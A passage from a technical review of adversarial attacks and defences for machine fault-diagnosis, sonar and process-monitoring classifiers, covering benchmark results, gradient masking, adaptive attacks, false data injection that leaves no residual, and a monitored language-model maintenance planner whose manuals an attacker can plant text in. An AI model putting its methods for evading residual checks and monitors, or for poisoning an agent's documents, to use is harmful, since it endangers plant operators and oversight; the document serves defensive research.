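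The ship figures are for a spectrogram and the bearing figures are for a waveform, so the units are not strictly the same. The difference may be small. With a standard deviation of 10 decibels, a budget of 0.06 changes the amplitude in each cell by about 7 per cent. That corresponds to an SNR of about 23 decibels in the sound, close to the 24 decibels in the spectrogram. This assumes that a sound with the altered spectrogram exists.

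The table shows the perturbations researchers used, which may be much larger than needed. Only Perales Gómez and colleagues stopped altering each sample once the attack succeeded. The fourth row suggests that Chen and Yan could have used much smaller ones.

The order of the rows roughly follows the length of the input. The process windows, with 260 readings, needed the largest perturbations, and the ship spectrograms, with 65,536 cells, needed the smallest. The square-root rule predicts a 24-decibel gap between the two, and the table shows a gap of 20 to 35 decibels. The agreement could be a coincidence, because there are so few studies and each used different networks, scales and data splits.

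No study appears to have tested attacks on both machine and ship classifiers under one protocol. A fair comparison would use the same network architecture, window length and standardisation for both signals. It would keep all recordings of any one bearing or vessel on the same side of the train-test split, and search for the smallest perturbation that changes each correct prediction.

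## Trials of defences built into the model

Changing how a classifier is trained, or how its input is prepared, can reduce the harm a perturbation does. Researchers who propose such a defence for sensor data usually test it against one or two attacks. Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran six attacks on three networks using the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, first without protection, then with each of five defences and with a combination of two of them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for bearings or ship sounds.

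### Six attacks on three unprotected networks

The three networks classify windows of 32 time steps from 52 channels, or 1,664 readings. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has two layers and about 3.5 million weights. The GRU network, with about 205,000 weights, reads the time steps in order and carries a summary from each to the next. The temporal convolutional network (TCN), with about 152,000 weights, slides filters along the window and uses only past readings at each point. On clean data, accuracy was 89 per cent for the MLP, 91 per cent for the GRU and 90 per cent for the TCN.

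All the attacks used the same perturbation budgets, from 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) need the model's gradients. DeepFool estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, steps towards it and repeats until the predicted class changes. C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. Random noise needs no knowledge of the model, because it adds or subtracts ε at each reading with equal probability.

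The sixth is a transfer attack that needs only the target model's inputs and outputs. It runs FGSM on a small surrogate trained to reproduce the target's outputs. Its name in the benchmark is "FGSM distillation", but "distilled-surrogate attack" avoids confusion with a defence also called distillation.

With a very small perturbation (ε = 0.015, an SNR of about 36 decibels), FGSM reduced the MLP's accuracy from 89 to 60 per cent, the GRU's to 55 and the TCN's to 57. An attack using the distilled surrogate reduced the GRU's accuracy to 71 per cent and the TCN's to 62. Random noise of the same size lowered these two networks' accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the losses came from the computed direction of the perturbations. Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider the surrogate attack the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous.

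At larger budgets, the results are weaker evidence about adversarial attacks because random noise is nearly as harmful. At ε = 0.06, the GRU's accuracy was 54 per cent under random noise and 46 per cent under FGSM. In the simple weighted-sum model, a perturbation aligned with 1,664 weights should have the same effect as random noise about 41 times its size. Here the ratio was only about four, since noise at 0.06 did about as much harm as FGSM at 0.015.

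Standardisation may explain this. A few faults that drive the plant far from its usual state would inflate each channel's standard deviation, and a perturbation of 0.06 standard deviations could then exceed the channel's normal fluctuation. If so, a covert attacker would have to use perturbations near the bottom of the benchmark's range.

PGD was also not always the strongest attack. On the unprotected MLP, accuracy under PGD stayed at 46 per cent from ε = 0.09 upwards, while DeepFool and C&W reduced it to 24 per cent at ε = 0.3. A defence should therefore be judged against whichever attack reduces accuracy most. The published DeepFool and C&W results for the MLP are identical at all eleven budgets, so one set may be a copy of the other.

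### How the five defences work

**Adversarial training** adds attacked windows, with their correct labels, to the training data. With x′ for the attacked version of a window x, the network minimises

J(x, y) + λ × J(x′, y)

where λ sets the weight of the attacked windows. The researchers used equal numbers of clean and attacked windows.

The results depended strongly on the attack used in training. Training with FGSM at a fixed ε of 0.1 left the TCN's clean accuracy at 90 per cent but did not protect it at ε = 0.05 or 0.2. A network that withstood a budget of 0.1 would also withstand any smaller one, so this network had probably learned to recognise the pattern that FGSM makes at 0.1. Drawing ε at random from the whole range gave broader protection but lowered clean accuracy to 78 per cent. Training with PGD instead of FGSM lowered clean accuracy to 77 per cent but gave the best protection,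 and the researchers used this version in the final comparison.

A defensive autoencoder is a second network placed in front of the classifier and trained to rebuild clean windows from noisy ones, in the hope that it will also remove an attacker's perturbation. Its output loses some detail, and the TCN behind it scored 75 per cent on clean data. Retraining the TCN on the rebuilt windows raised this to 77 per cent.

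**Quantisation** rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values. With 32 values the TCN scored 82 per cent on clean data, and with 256 it scored 90 per cent, the same as without rounding.

Rounding removes small changes, the basis of this defence, less effectively than one might expect. Suppose the permitted values are 0.25 apart and an attacker raises a reading by 0.06. The reading moves to the next value only if it was already within 0.06 of the rounding threshold, which happens about 24 per cent of the time, and it then moves by the full 0.25. The average change is 0.24 × 0.25, or 0.06, the same as the attacker's change. An attack that relies on the sum of many small changes therefore survives rounding, except in readings that hardly vary and never come near a threshold.

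During training, **gradient regularisation** takes a step of length 0.001 from each window in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and penalises any change in the network's output. This flattens the output around each training window, but does not directly constrain it a tenth of a standard deviation away.

**Defensive distillation** trains a second network, the student, on the probabilities that the first one produces. These come from the softmax formula with a temperature T:

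pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes, so the student can learn which faults resemble one another. The benchmark used T = 100.

### Results at the largest budget

The table gives the TCN's accuracy in per cent. The first column is for very weak noise and is close to clean accuracy. The other columns are for ε = 0.3.

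| Defence | Noise, ε = 0.015 | Noise | FGSM | PGD | Distilled surrogate | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 42 | 31 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 77 | 76 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Autoencoder | 75 | 72 | 60 | 66 | 53 | 75 | 64 |
| Quantisation, 32 values | 82 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 37 | 81 | 71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 79 | 48 | 20 | 19 | 35 | 17 | 5 |
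| Distillation | 91 | 42 | 87 | 81 | 26 | 56 | 23 |
| FGSM training on quantised data | 86 | 76 | 75 | 42 | 74 | 74 | 76 |

Adversarial training with PGD gave the most consistent protection, with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy on each of the three networks under PGD, DeepFool and C&W attacks. The autoencoder came second, with its lowest accuracy, 53 per cent, on the TCN.

Gradient regularisation helped only against small adversarial perturbations. Under FGSM at ε = 0.03 it kept the TCN at 78 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the unprotected network. The two networks were level at ε = 0.09, and the regularised one did worse at ε = 0.3. Regularisation worked much better against random noise, keeping the TCN at 79 per cent at ε = 0.12, compared with 49 per cent for the unprotected network.

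Quantisation looks strong against DeepFool and C&W but useless against FGSM, which is surprising because C&W is usually the stronger attack. DeepFool and C&W look for perturbations that only just change the answer, so rounding can easily restore the original one. FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget, and its success shows that harmful perturbations exist within that budget. The 81 per cent under DeepFool therefore reflects the small perturbations at which that attack stops. One published figure for quantisation is also doubtful, because the MLP's accuracy under PGD rises from 53 per cent at ε = 0.09 to 74 at 0.12, then falls to 38 at 0.15.

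### Gradient masking

With distillation, the TCN kept 87 per cent accuracy and the MLP 88 per cent under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Random-sign noise at the same budget reduced the TCN's accuracy to 42 per cent, whereas PGD reduced it only to 81 per cent. Every such noise pattern lies within PGD's budget, so a working PGD attack would have found a perturbation at least as harmful. PGD failed because the network's gradients were unusable, a problem known as gradient masking.

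This happens because, in the usual form of the method, the student trains at a high temperature T and then runs at T = 1. To give one class a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent at T = 100, the student must learn raw scores about 460 apart. At T = 1, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of e⁻⁴⁶⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM does not change the input.

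Distillation leaves the class boundaries where they were, and an attacker can find them with a surrogate model, which has ordinary gradients. A surrogate attack reduced the distilled TCN's accuracy to 26 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the unprotected TCN under the same attack. C&W, which in its original form works on the raw scores, reduced the distilled TCN's accuracy to 23 per cent. Pozdnyakov and colleagues classify distillation as a masking technique and note that other attacks remain a threat.

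The autoencoder shows a weaker sign of the same problem. At ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack did more damage than PGD with full access on all three networks, with scores of 53 against 66 per cent on the TCN, 52 against 74 on the GRU, and 51 against 56 on the MLP. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well, so either the autoencoder's gradients mislead PGD or the PGD settings were poor. The autoencoder's true robustness is therefore probably lower than its PGD score.

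### What an adaptive attack would involve

Carlini and Wagner published their attack in 2017 and used it to show that many proposed defences failed against a stronger adversary, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts. Since then, researchers who test image defences have tried to attack the defence itself, and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives a recent example. The attacker computes gradients through every part of the defended system. If the defence contains a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

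Other checks need less effort. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which also studies images, reports accuracy under PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. If accuracy stops falling after a few steps, the attack may have stalled. The paper also tests with perturbations from a separate network and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The Tennessee Eastman benchmark covers part of this list. Its surrogate and noise attacks exposed the weakness of distillation without being designed for it. Pozdnyakov and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who can also attack the defence, but they describe no attack tailored to any of the five defences. A tailored attack on quantisation would compute gradients as if rounding left the reading unchanged. One on distillation would divide the raw scores by 100 before computing the loss. Adversarial training adds no component for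 an attacker to get round, so PGD is already close to a tailored attack, provided its step size and number of steps are adequate. Pozdnyakov and colleagues publish neither setting, and a check with more steps and several random starts would make the 73 per cent more convincing.

Defences for other sensors have the same gap. ROSAR tested its retrained sonar detectors only against the PGD tool that had generated their training images, and the drone that subtracts an interfering sound was never tested against a loudspeaker that changed its sound.

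### Adversarial training on quantised data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues propose a combined defence in which they attack the training data with FGSM at ε = 0.1, round the result and train the network on it. They argue that rounding weakens the attack enough for the network to learn from it and still classify the faults correctly. Accuracy on clean data was 79 per cent with rounding to 32 values and 89 per cent with 256, one point below the unprotected TCN.

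The combination kept the TCN's accuracy at 74 per cent or better under five of the six attacks at ε = 0.3. The exception was PGD, which reduced it to 68 per cent at ε = 0.06, 58 at 0.09 and 42 at 0.3. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the protected MLP scored 44 per cent and the unprotected one 46. One would expect a network trained only on single-step examples to do much better against FGSM than against PGD, and rounding to 256 values is too fine to make up the difference. The MLP was also weak against the distilled surrogate, scoring 52 per cent.

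The combination therefore suits plants where perturbations are likely to be small and accuracy must not drop, while PGD training suits plants likely to face determined attackers.

A rough calculation shows how much this choice depends on the frequency of attacks. Let p be the share of windows that an attacker alters with a budget of 0.06. At that budget the most successful attack left the unprotected TCN with 42 per cent, the combination with 68 and PGD training with 76. Average accuracy in per cent is then

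- unprotected: 90 − 48p
- combination: 89 − 21p
- PGD training: 77 − p

The combination performs better than the unprotected network once an attacker alters about 4 per cent of windows. PGD training performs better than the unprotected network once about 28 per cent are altered, but better than the combination only from 60 per cent.

Averages understate the value of a defence, because an attacker can choose when to strike and a single hidden fault may do more harm than many mislabelled windows. But a network whose error rate without an attack rises from 10 to 23 per cent may lose its operators' trust before any attack occurs. The benchmark reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra errors are false alarms, missed faults or confusion between faults.

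Some of this loss may be unavoidable. If a fault shifts a set of readings by less than ε, an attacker limited to ε can cancel the shift, so a network that withstands such an attacker cannot rely on that shift to detect the fault. PGD training at a fixed ε of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy almost as much as training over the full range, which suggests that the faults the network no longer recognises are ones with very slight signs. The benchmark did not test this explanation, but accuracy figures for each fault would show whether it is correct.

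All the numbers above come from a simulator. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared eleven anomaly detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated an intruder but did not exploit any model's gradients. On the simulator, a group of classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Detection rates were lower on the real records, by amounts that varied with detector and disturbance, but detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other. If defences behave as detectors do, their order in the Tennessee Eastman table is more likely to hold in a real plant than their percentages.

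### Adversarial training for bearings and single variables

*SCS-JPGD* applies adversarial training to the CWRU bearing data. As in the Tennessee Eastman study, the network minimises the sum of its loss on clean windows and on attacked ones, here with a budget of 0.009. The training raised accuracy on attacked windows from 2 to 40 per cent across the four shaft speeds to 60 to 74 per cent, with an average of 68 per cent after training.

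The abstract gives a higher figure, an average accuracy of 84.6 per cent after adversarial samples were added. That equals the mean of the clean accuracy (99.80 per cent) and the attacked accuracy (69.47 per cent) at 1,797 revolutions per minute, the speed with the best clean result.

Clean accuracy also rose, from between 70 and 91 per cent to between 90 and 99.8 per cent. This is the opposite of the Tennessee Eastman result, probably because the unprotected networks had not finished learning an easy task and the attacked copies doubled the number of examples in each batch. Some of the gain under attack may also come from better training in general. A fair comparison would give the unprotected network the same number of examples, with random noise in place of the attack.

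The study also tested the trained network only against the kind of attack used in training, and the protection failed at a budget of 0.05. The printed training algorithm generates its examples in a single step, as FGSM does, although the text describes many steps. If the code followed the printed algorithm, the network may also be weak against PGD, as the combination was in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark.

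Zhuo and colleagues used the one-variable attack in the same way, training their process classifiers on samples in which the attack had altered a single reading. They report that this defended efficiently against the attack and improved the classifiers' accuracy. The accuracy gain is plausible because the neural network had made many errors on clean samples and could benefit from more examples near the class boundaries. Protection against an intruder who controls one instrument is useful, but it is little evidence of protection against one who makes small changes to all of them. In the weighted-sum picture, one-variable training flattens the few steepest slopes, while FGSM adds up all the slopes, including the gentle ones.

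### Chen and Yan's normalisation layer

Chen and Yan propose the normalisation step that AlexNet lacked as a general defence, placed before the first layer:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a batch of training windows, and the network learns γ and b. These steps are batch normalisation, a standard aid to training. Adding the layer made AlexNet more resistant to FGSM and PGD. Removing normalisation from the other networks made attacks succeed more often, by varying amounts. The researchers published these results only as a chart.

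Chen and Yan attribute the effect to amplification. Scaling the signals to between 0 and 1 squeezes the classes together, and the layer spreads them out again. But the layer amplifies the attacker's perturbation by the same factor, which is about eight if σ is 0.12. Any real gain must come from the different weights a network learns when it trains on normalised signals.

The untargeted results are also evidence against the normalisation layer as a defence. The five networks that already had normalisation still misclassified between 92 and 99.95 per cent of windows under untargeted PGD. Normalisation was associated with resistance only to targeted attacks, and that evidence is weak because PGD's zero success rate against the one-dimensional CNN may be due to masking or a poorly tuned attack.

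No one has published an adaptive attack on the layer. A simple test would be to compute targeted perturbations on the AlexNet without the layer, where PGD works well, and try them on the AlexNet with the layer. If many succeeded, the layer would be hiding the gradient without removing the weakness.

### Other meanings of "adversarial" and "robust"

Many papers on machines and sonar use the same vocabulary for a different problem, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about attacks.

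In bearing diagnosis, "robust" often means resistant to background noise. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026), for example, tests its network on CWRU signals with random noise at seven levels. Such noise is not designed to mislead the network, so resisting it does not guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks. In the Tennessee Eastman results, gradient regularisation kept the TCN at 79 per cent under random noise at ε = 0.12, but at 37 per cent under PGD with the same budget.

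The closest relative of a defence in ship recognition is a method by Xie, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Advancing underwater acoustic target recognition via adaptive data pruning and smoothness-inducing regularization*. For each training recording, the program makes a copy with random noise at an SNR of 5 to 30 decibels. It then adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the two versions:

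loss = J(x, y) + α × [ KL(p, p̃) + KL(p̃, p) ]

Here p and p̃ are the predictions for the clean and noisy versions, α is 2, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The noisy copy is not used in the loss against the true label, so a copy that sounds unlike anything at sea does little harm.

With mel-spectrograms and nine ShipsEar classes, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 82.8 per cent. Ordinary training on the noisy copies reached only 77.7. A second step, which removes near-identical segments from the training data, brought accuracy to 88.8 per cent. On DeepShip, accuracy rose less, from 74.9 to 77.1 and then to 78.8 per cent.

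The team did not test any attack, and under the weighted-sum model the method would probably give little protection. Random noise of typical size a shifts a score with n inputs as much as an aligned perturbation of size a/√n. Noise 5 decibels below the signal has 56 per cent of its amplitude. If that noise acted directly on a spectrogram of 65,536 cells, a network unaffected by it would be safe against an aligned perturbation of only about 0.002 standard deviations (0.56/256). The smallest budget that Feng and colleagues used on their ship classifiers was 0.01.

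In *Training with Noise Adversarial Network*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues use "noise attacks" to mean speckle, the graininess that scattered echoes cause in sonar images. During training, a small side network takes the detector's internal features as input and sets how much speckle-like noise to add to them. The team collected 216 sonar images of shipwrecks, plane wreckage and bodies, and set aside 48 for testing before cutting the images into overlapping crops, so no image contributed to both the training and test sets. Mean average precision rose by 8.9 per cent. Although the method is called adversarial, the published loss has the detector and the side network minimise the same total, so the side network is not trained to find the most harmful noise.

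"Adversarial" also describes a training method that makes a classifier less sensitive to recording conditions. One part of the network learns to predict from the internal features how the signal was recorded, while another learns features that prevent this but still identify the target. Xie and colleagues used this method in their later work on wind, depth and range, and reached 80.95 per cent on twelve ShipsEar classes. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, lists several papers on bearings that apply it to changes of speed and load. If it works, this training removes cues specific to the test rig or the harbour, so an attacker could no longer exploit them. None of this work measures whether that makes attacks harder.

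Finally, some researchers use adversarial examples as extra training data for an intrusion detector. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) used eleven days of records from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, including four days with a total of 36 staged attacks. They altered records from those four days with a gradient method that changes a few readings at a time, added the 112,480 altered records to normal data, and trained three tree-based classifiers. The study's best-known figure is 95 per cent accuracy on real attacks.

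That test shows whether the detector recognises recorded intrusions, but not whether it withstands adversarial examples. The 95 per cent score is also less impressive than it looks, because 396,019 of the 449,919 test records are normal and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88 per cent. The training samples were also slightly altered versions of records from the same four days, so the detector had in effect seen much of the test data.

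### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) contrasts this with defences that have only passed tests and may still fail against an adaptive attacker. Nobody appears to have published a defence for a fault diagnosis model or a sonar classifier that was certified or tested against adaptive attacks by the end of 2026. Work on related problems gives some idea of what such a defence could achieve.

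The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and reports the most frequent answer. If that answer is frequent enough, it is guaranteed to stay the same for every perturbation whose overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) is below a radius R. If a share P of the noisy copies receive that answer, R is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 99.9 per cent gives R = 3.1σ. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) uses the method for a gas sensor and describes how more noise increases the guaranteed radius but lowers ordinary accuracy. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies it to time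 series in general.

A perturbation that changes all n inputs by ε has a length of ε√n, so the guarantee covers budgets up to R/√n. If the noise has half the signal's standard deviation (an SNR of 6 decibels) and the classifier still gives the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time, R is about 1.55. The guarantee then covers a budget of 0.034 standard deviations for a bearing window of 2,048 samples, but only 0.006 for a ship spectrogram of 65,536 cells. Bearing networks designed for heavy noise might be good candidates for smoothing, which needs a classifier that works on noisy inputs. Smoothing looks less promising for the Tennessee Eastman process, where the regularised TCN began to lose accuracy when noise exceeded about 0.12 standard deviations. Smoothing with that much noise would certify a budget of at most 0.009, below the smallest that the benchmark tried.

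In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) argue that the length of the difference between two signals is the wrong measure for time series. If a machine runs slightly late, every sample changes and this length is large, though nothing important has happened. They instead use dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts one signal to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Their method smooths the score of an anomaly detector, which only separates normal from abnormal, and converts the guaranteed radius r into a guarantee on the time-warping distance. In tests with time-warping attacks, it improved the F1 score by up to 18.7 per cent over ordinary smoothing.

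The conversion gives a guarantee only if r exceeds a quantity that grows with the difference between each sample and its near neighbours. That difference can be small in a slowly changing process signal, but a bearing's ringing, at several thousand hertz, may swing through most of its range within two or three samples. If the typical difference is about one standard deviation, the quantity for a window of 2,048 samples is about √2,048, or 45. Reaching r = 45 would take noise about 15 times as strong as the vibration, and no classifier could diagnose faults through that much noise. The conversion would therefore give no useful guarantee for raw vibration.

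Formal verification computes every output a network could produce from a bounded set of inputs, without using random noise. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) applied it to networks that estimate the remaining life of equipment and the charge of batteries. These networks output a number instead of a fault class, but an estimate of remaining life informs the same maintenance decisions as a diagnosis. Extending the method to a bearing classifier would mean tracking 2,048 inputs through every layer, and Aubard and colleagues found that exact proof was infeasible for their much larger sonar detector.

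## Trials of checks outside the classifier

An operator can test whether the classifier's input or answer makes physical sense without changing the classifier. The simplest tests limit the signal's energy, either overall or in separate frequency bands. An overall limit stops only large perturbations. FITA, which imitates another state's spectrum, moves the signal towards a pattern that band limits allow. Stronger checks compare a reading with other readings or with a physical law. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on industrial controllers, points out that only a range check is possible when a reading has no fixed relation to any other variable.

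### Sensors that check one another

If a tank has three thermometers, a majority vote gives the right temperature when one reading is false, but not when two are false and agree. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites the general condition that a program can recover the true state of a system despite q falsified sensors only if it could still compute the state after losing any 2q sensors. Otherwise, two different states could each explain all but q of the readings, and the program could not tell which was real.

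Recovering a system's true state normally fails once an attacker controls more than half the sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) describes this limit as inherent in linear systems. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that work beyond it under certain conditions, which an engineer would have to verify for the plant. Extra sensors also help little if they all report through one device. In the factory Kim and colleagues describe, an intruder who controlled the embedded device could alter every reading at once.

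### Why a consistent perturbation leaves no residual

Most plants don't have duplicate sensors, but their readings are related. For example, if two pipes carry 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour into a third, the third pipe's meter should read 100. If an intruder raises the first reading to 50, the first two readings add up to 10 more than the third. This mismatch, called a residual, can set off an alarm. If the intruder also raises the third reading to 110, the residual disappears.

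Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general case. They write the m meter readings as

z = Hx + e

where x holds the n quantities that describe the state of the grid, H holds the known relations between state and readings, and e is measurement error. Software finds the best-fitting estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too long. An attacker now adds Hc to the readings, for any c. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

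(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is exactly the old residual, so no threshold on it can reveal that the estimate is wrong by c, however large the attacker makes c.

An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct such a change. In the pipe example m is 3 and n is 2, so any two meters are enough. In a large system, far fewer than m − n may be enough, because each quantity affects only the meters near it. On a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed 10 to put a chosen error into one quantity. The attacker also needs to know H, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally kept in the grid company's control centre. Liu and colleagues add that an experienced operator may notice something odd even when the residual is normal.

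The same reasoning applies to gradient attacks. FGSM chooses the sign of each change from the classifier's gradient and ignores H, so part of its perturbation usually breaks the relations and leaves a residual. An attacker who knows H can remove that part at every step of PGD. If the perturbation is not specially aligned with the relations, about n/m of its energy remains. With 52 readings and five independent relations, that is 47/52, or about 90 per cent, so a check with few relations does little to limit such an attacker.

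### How much a physical law takes from an attacker

Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, tested a physical rule as a check on six years of data from pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their model estimates the flow on every street and requires that people who enter a junction also leave it, with an allowance for doorways and transit stops. Against an attacker with full access to the model and control of one counter, the rule cut the worst error in the estimated flows by 54 per cent. When the attacker controlled a third of the counters, the rule cut it by only 19 per cent. Only 1.18 per cent of the walkable street segments had a counter, which left the attacker a lot of freedom to distort the estimates.

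Sparse instrumentation also limits industrial checks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of the 36 attacks staged on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, in which rules mined from the plant's records flagged only 13 to 16. Attacks on stages without meters and changes within ordinary noise broke no rule.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network that diagnoses a bearing fault and estimates the knock rate from the same 1,024 samples. A separate calculation uses the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed to give the rate that the diagnosed fault should produce. On the Paderborn recordings, the estimate was within 5 hertz of the calculated rate for 79 per cent of the fault diagnoses, and only 0.03 per cent of these matching diagnoses were wrong. The inner-race and outer-race rates of the CWRU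 bearing are about 53 hertz apart, so a tolerance of 5 hertz would easily separate them.

The test covered ordinary mistakes but no attacks. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the fault score can also compute the gradient of the frequency estimate, and could push both towards the same false answer. Taking the knock rate from the envelope spectrum, outside the network, would make this harder. A healthy bearing has no knock rate, so the comparison cannot confirm a diagnosis of "normal", which is the diagnosis an attacker would want in order to hide a fault.

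### Wear, weather or attack

A residual shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) tried to do so in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*. A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a plant and predicts what its instruments should read. In this study the plant was simulated, with four wells feeding a common pipe and 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow. The twin used twelve physical relations, including one that the well flows add up to the total and another that links the pressure drop at each well to the square of its flow. The researchers fitted the relations to normal operation only.

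A classifier took six-hour windows of residuals and related measures and estimated the probabilities of normal operation, a sensor fault, a weather effect and an attack. On windows where the deviation was large enough to see, its average F1 score over the four classes was 0.82. Without the twin's residuals, the score fell to 0.58.

The alarm went off in every attack episode of the main test, after a median of 1.7 hours. The classifier named the cause correctly in only 42 per cent of attacks when the alarm went off, and in 73 per cent six hours later. Some of the confusion is unavoidable because the simulator gives worn and falsified sensors similar drifts of similar size, so when only one instrument is affected, the data may not be enough to tell them apart.

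The researchers set illustrative costs: 60 units for ignoring an attack, 6 for calling the security team to a healthy site, and 3 for an analyst's review of a false alarm. Acting on the most probable cause cost 8.80 units per episode, about twice as much as escalating every alarm (4.28). Letting the program send doubtful cases to an analyst lowered the cost to 3.18, and waiting six hours before deciding lowered it to 2.56. These savings assume that the analyst recognises 95 per cent of attacks and that waiting costs nothing. Deciding at once becomes cheaper than waiting if an attack in progress does more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage per hour, which is under 1 per cent of the cost of missing it. The analyst also had a heavy workload, reviewing 55 per cent of all episodes with a real anomaly.

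In a further test, the attacker knew the twin and altered seven readings together to keep all the twin's residuals near zero. The alarm went off in 45 of 100 episodes, compared with about 8 expected by chance, but the classifier attributed only 2 to an attack. Aljumaily and colleagues think the alarms arose because their attacker ignored that temperatures lag behind flow, so a more careful attacker might set off fewer. The four well flows and the weather together determine all the other readings, so an attacker who keeps every reading consistent cannot falsify one pressure alone. Such an attacker can still make the site seem to produce more or less than it does.

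The twin also has to fit its site. When the system was moved unchanged to a second simulated site, it scored 0.15 and labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the twin on 60 normal episodes brought the score back to 0.83, but both sites followed the same formulas, and real sites will not follow them as closely.

### One perturbation for every engine

Some maintenance models predict how long a machine will last instead of naming a fault. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) attacked two networks that use readings from 14 sensors in NASA's turbofan data to estimate how many operating cycles a simulated jet engine has left. They computed one perturbation for all engines. Their program goes through the training windows and checks whether the current perturbation raises each prediction to at least 10 per cent above the true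 remaining life. If not, it adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the result to a set size limit. An intruder can then add the same perturbation to any window without further calculation.

With ε = 0.01 on sensors scaled from 0 to 1, the share of test windows for which remaining life was over-predicted by at least 10 per cent rose from 28 to 87 per cent for one network and from 21 to 82 per cent for the other. Each network was almost as vulnerable to the perturbation computed on the other network as to its own. But 10 per cent of a short remaining life is a small error, equal to two cycles for an engine with 20 left.

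### From a false reading to a work order

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested how such a perturbation affects maintenance decisions. In their system, a language model plans maintenance. It receives a predicted remaining life, looks up procedures in manuals and issues work orders. An attacker can plant text in the manuals, perturb the sensor data, or do both. The researchers refitted the universal perturbation to maximize prediction error. On their network, it lowered predictions by an average of 65 cycles, which led to needless maintenance of healthy engines, the opposite of the danger Basak described.

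ConfGuard puts one monitor before the planner and one after it. Both use an interval of 27.9 cycles either side of the predicted remaining life, which contained the true life in about 90 per cent of past cases. This method, conformal prediction, sets the margin from the model's errors on earlier data. Its guarantee fails under attack because attacked data no longer resemble the earlier data. The first monitor therefore relies on the physical rule that remaining life, capped at 125 cycles, never rises without a repair and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of operation.

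The monitor keeps the last 30 predictions it accepted for an engine, subtracts from each the cycles that have passed since, and takes the median. If an engine had a predicted 90 cycles ten cycles ago, it should now have at least 80. A new prediction of 40 has fallen 40 cycles too far, and the monitor sends the case to a person. A similar test catches predictions that rise, and a third catches intervals that extend too far below zero. If the clean prediction is a distance s inside the limit and the threshold is τ, an attack that shifts the prediction by Δ escapes only if

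Δ ≤ s + τ

The published figures imply a τ of about 20 cycles. The bound holds no matter how the attacker computes the perturbation, and even an attacker who knows the threshold cannot exceed it in one step.

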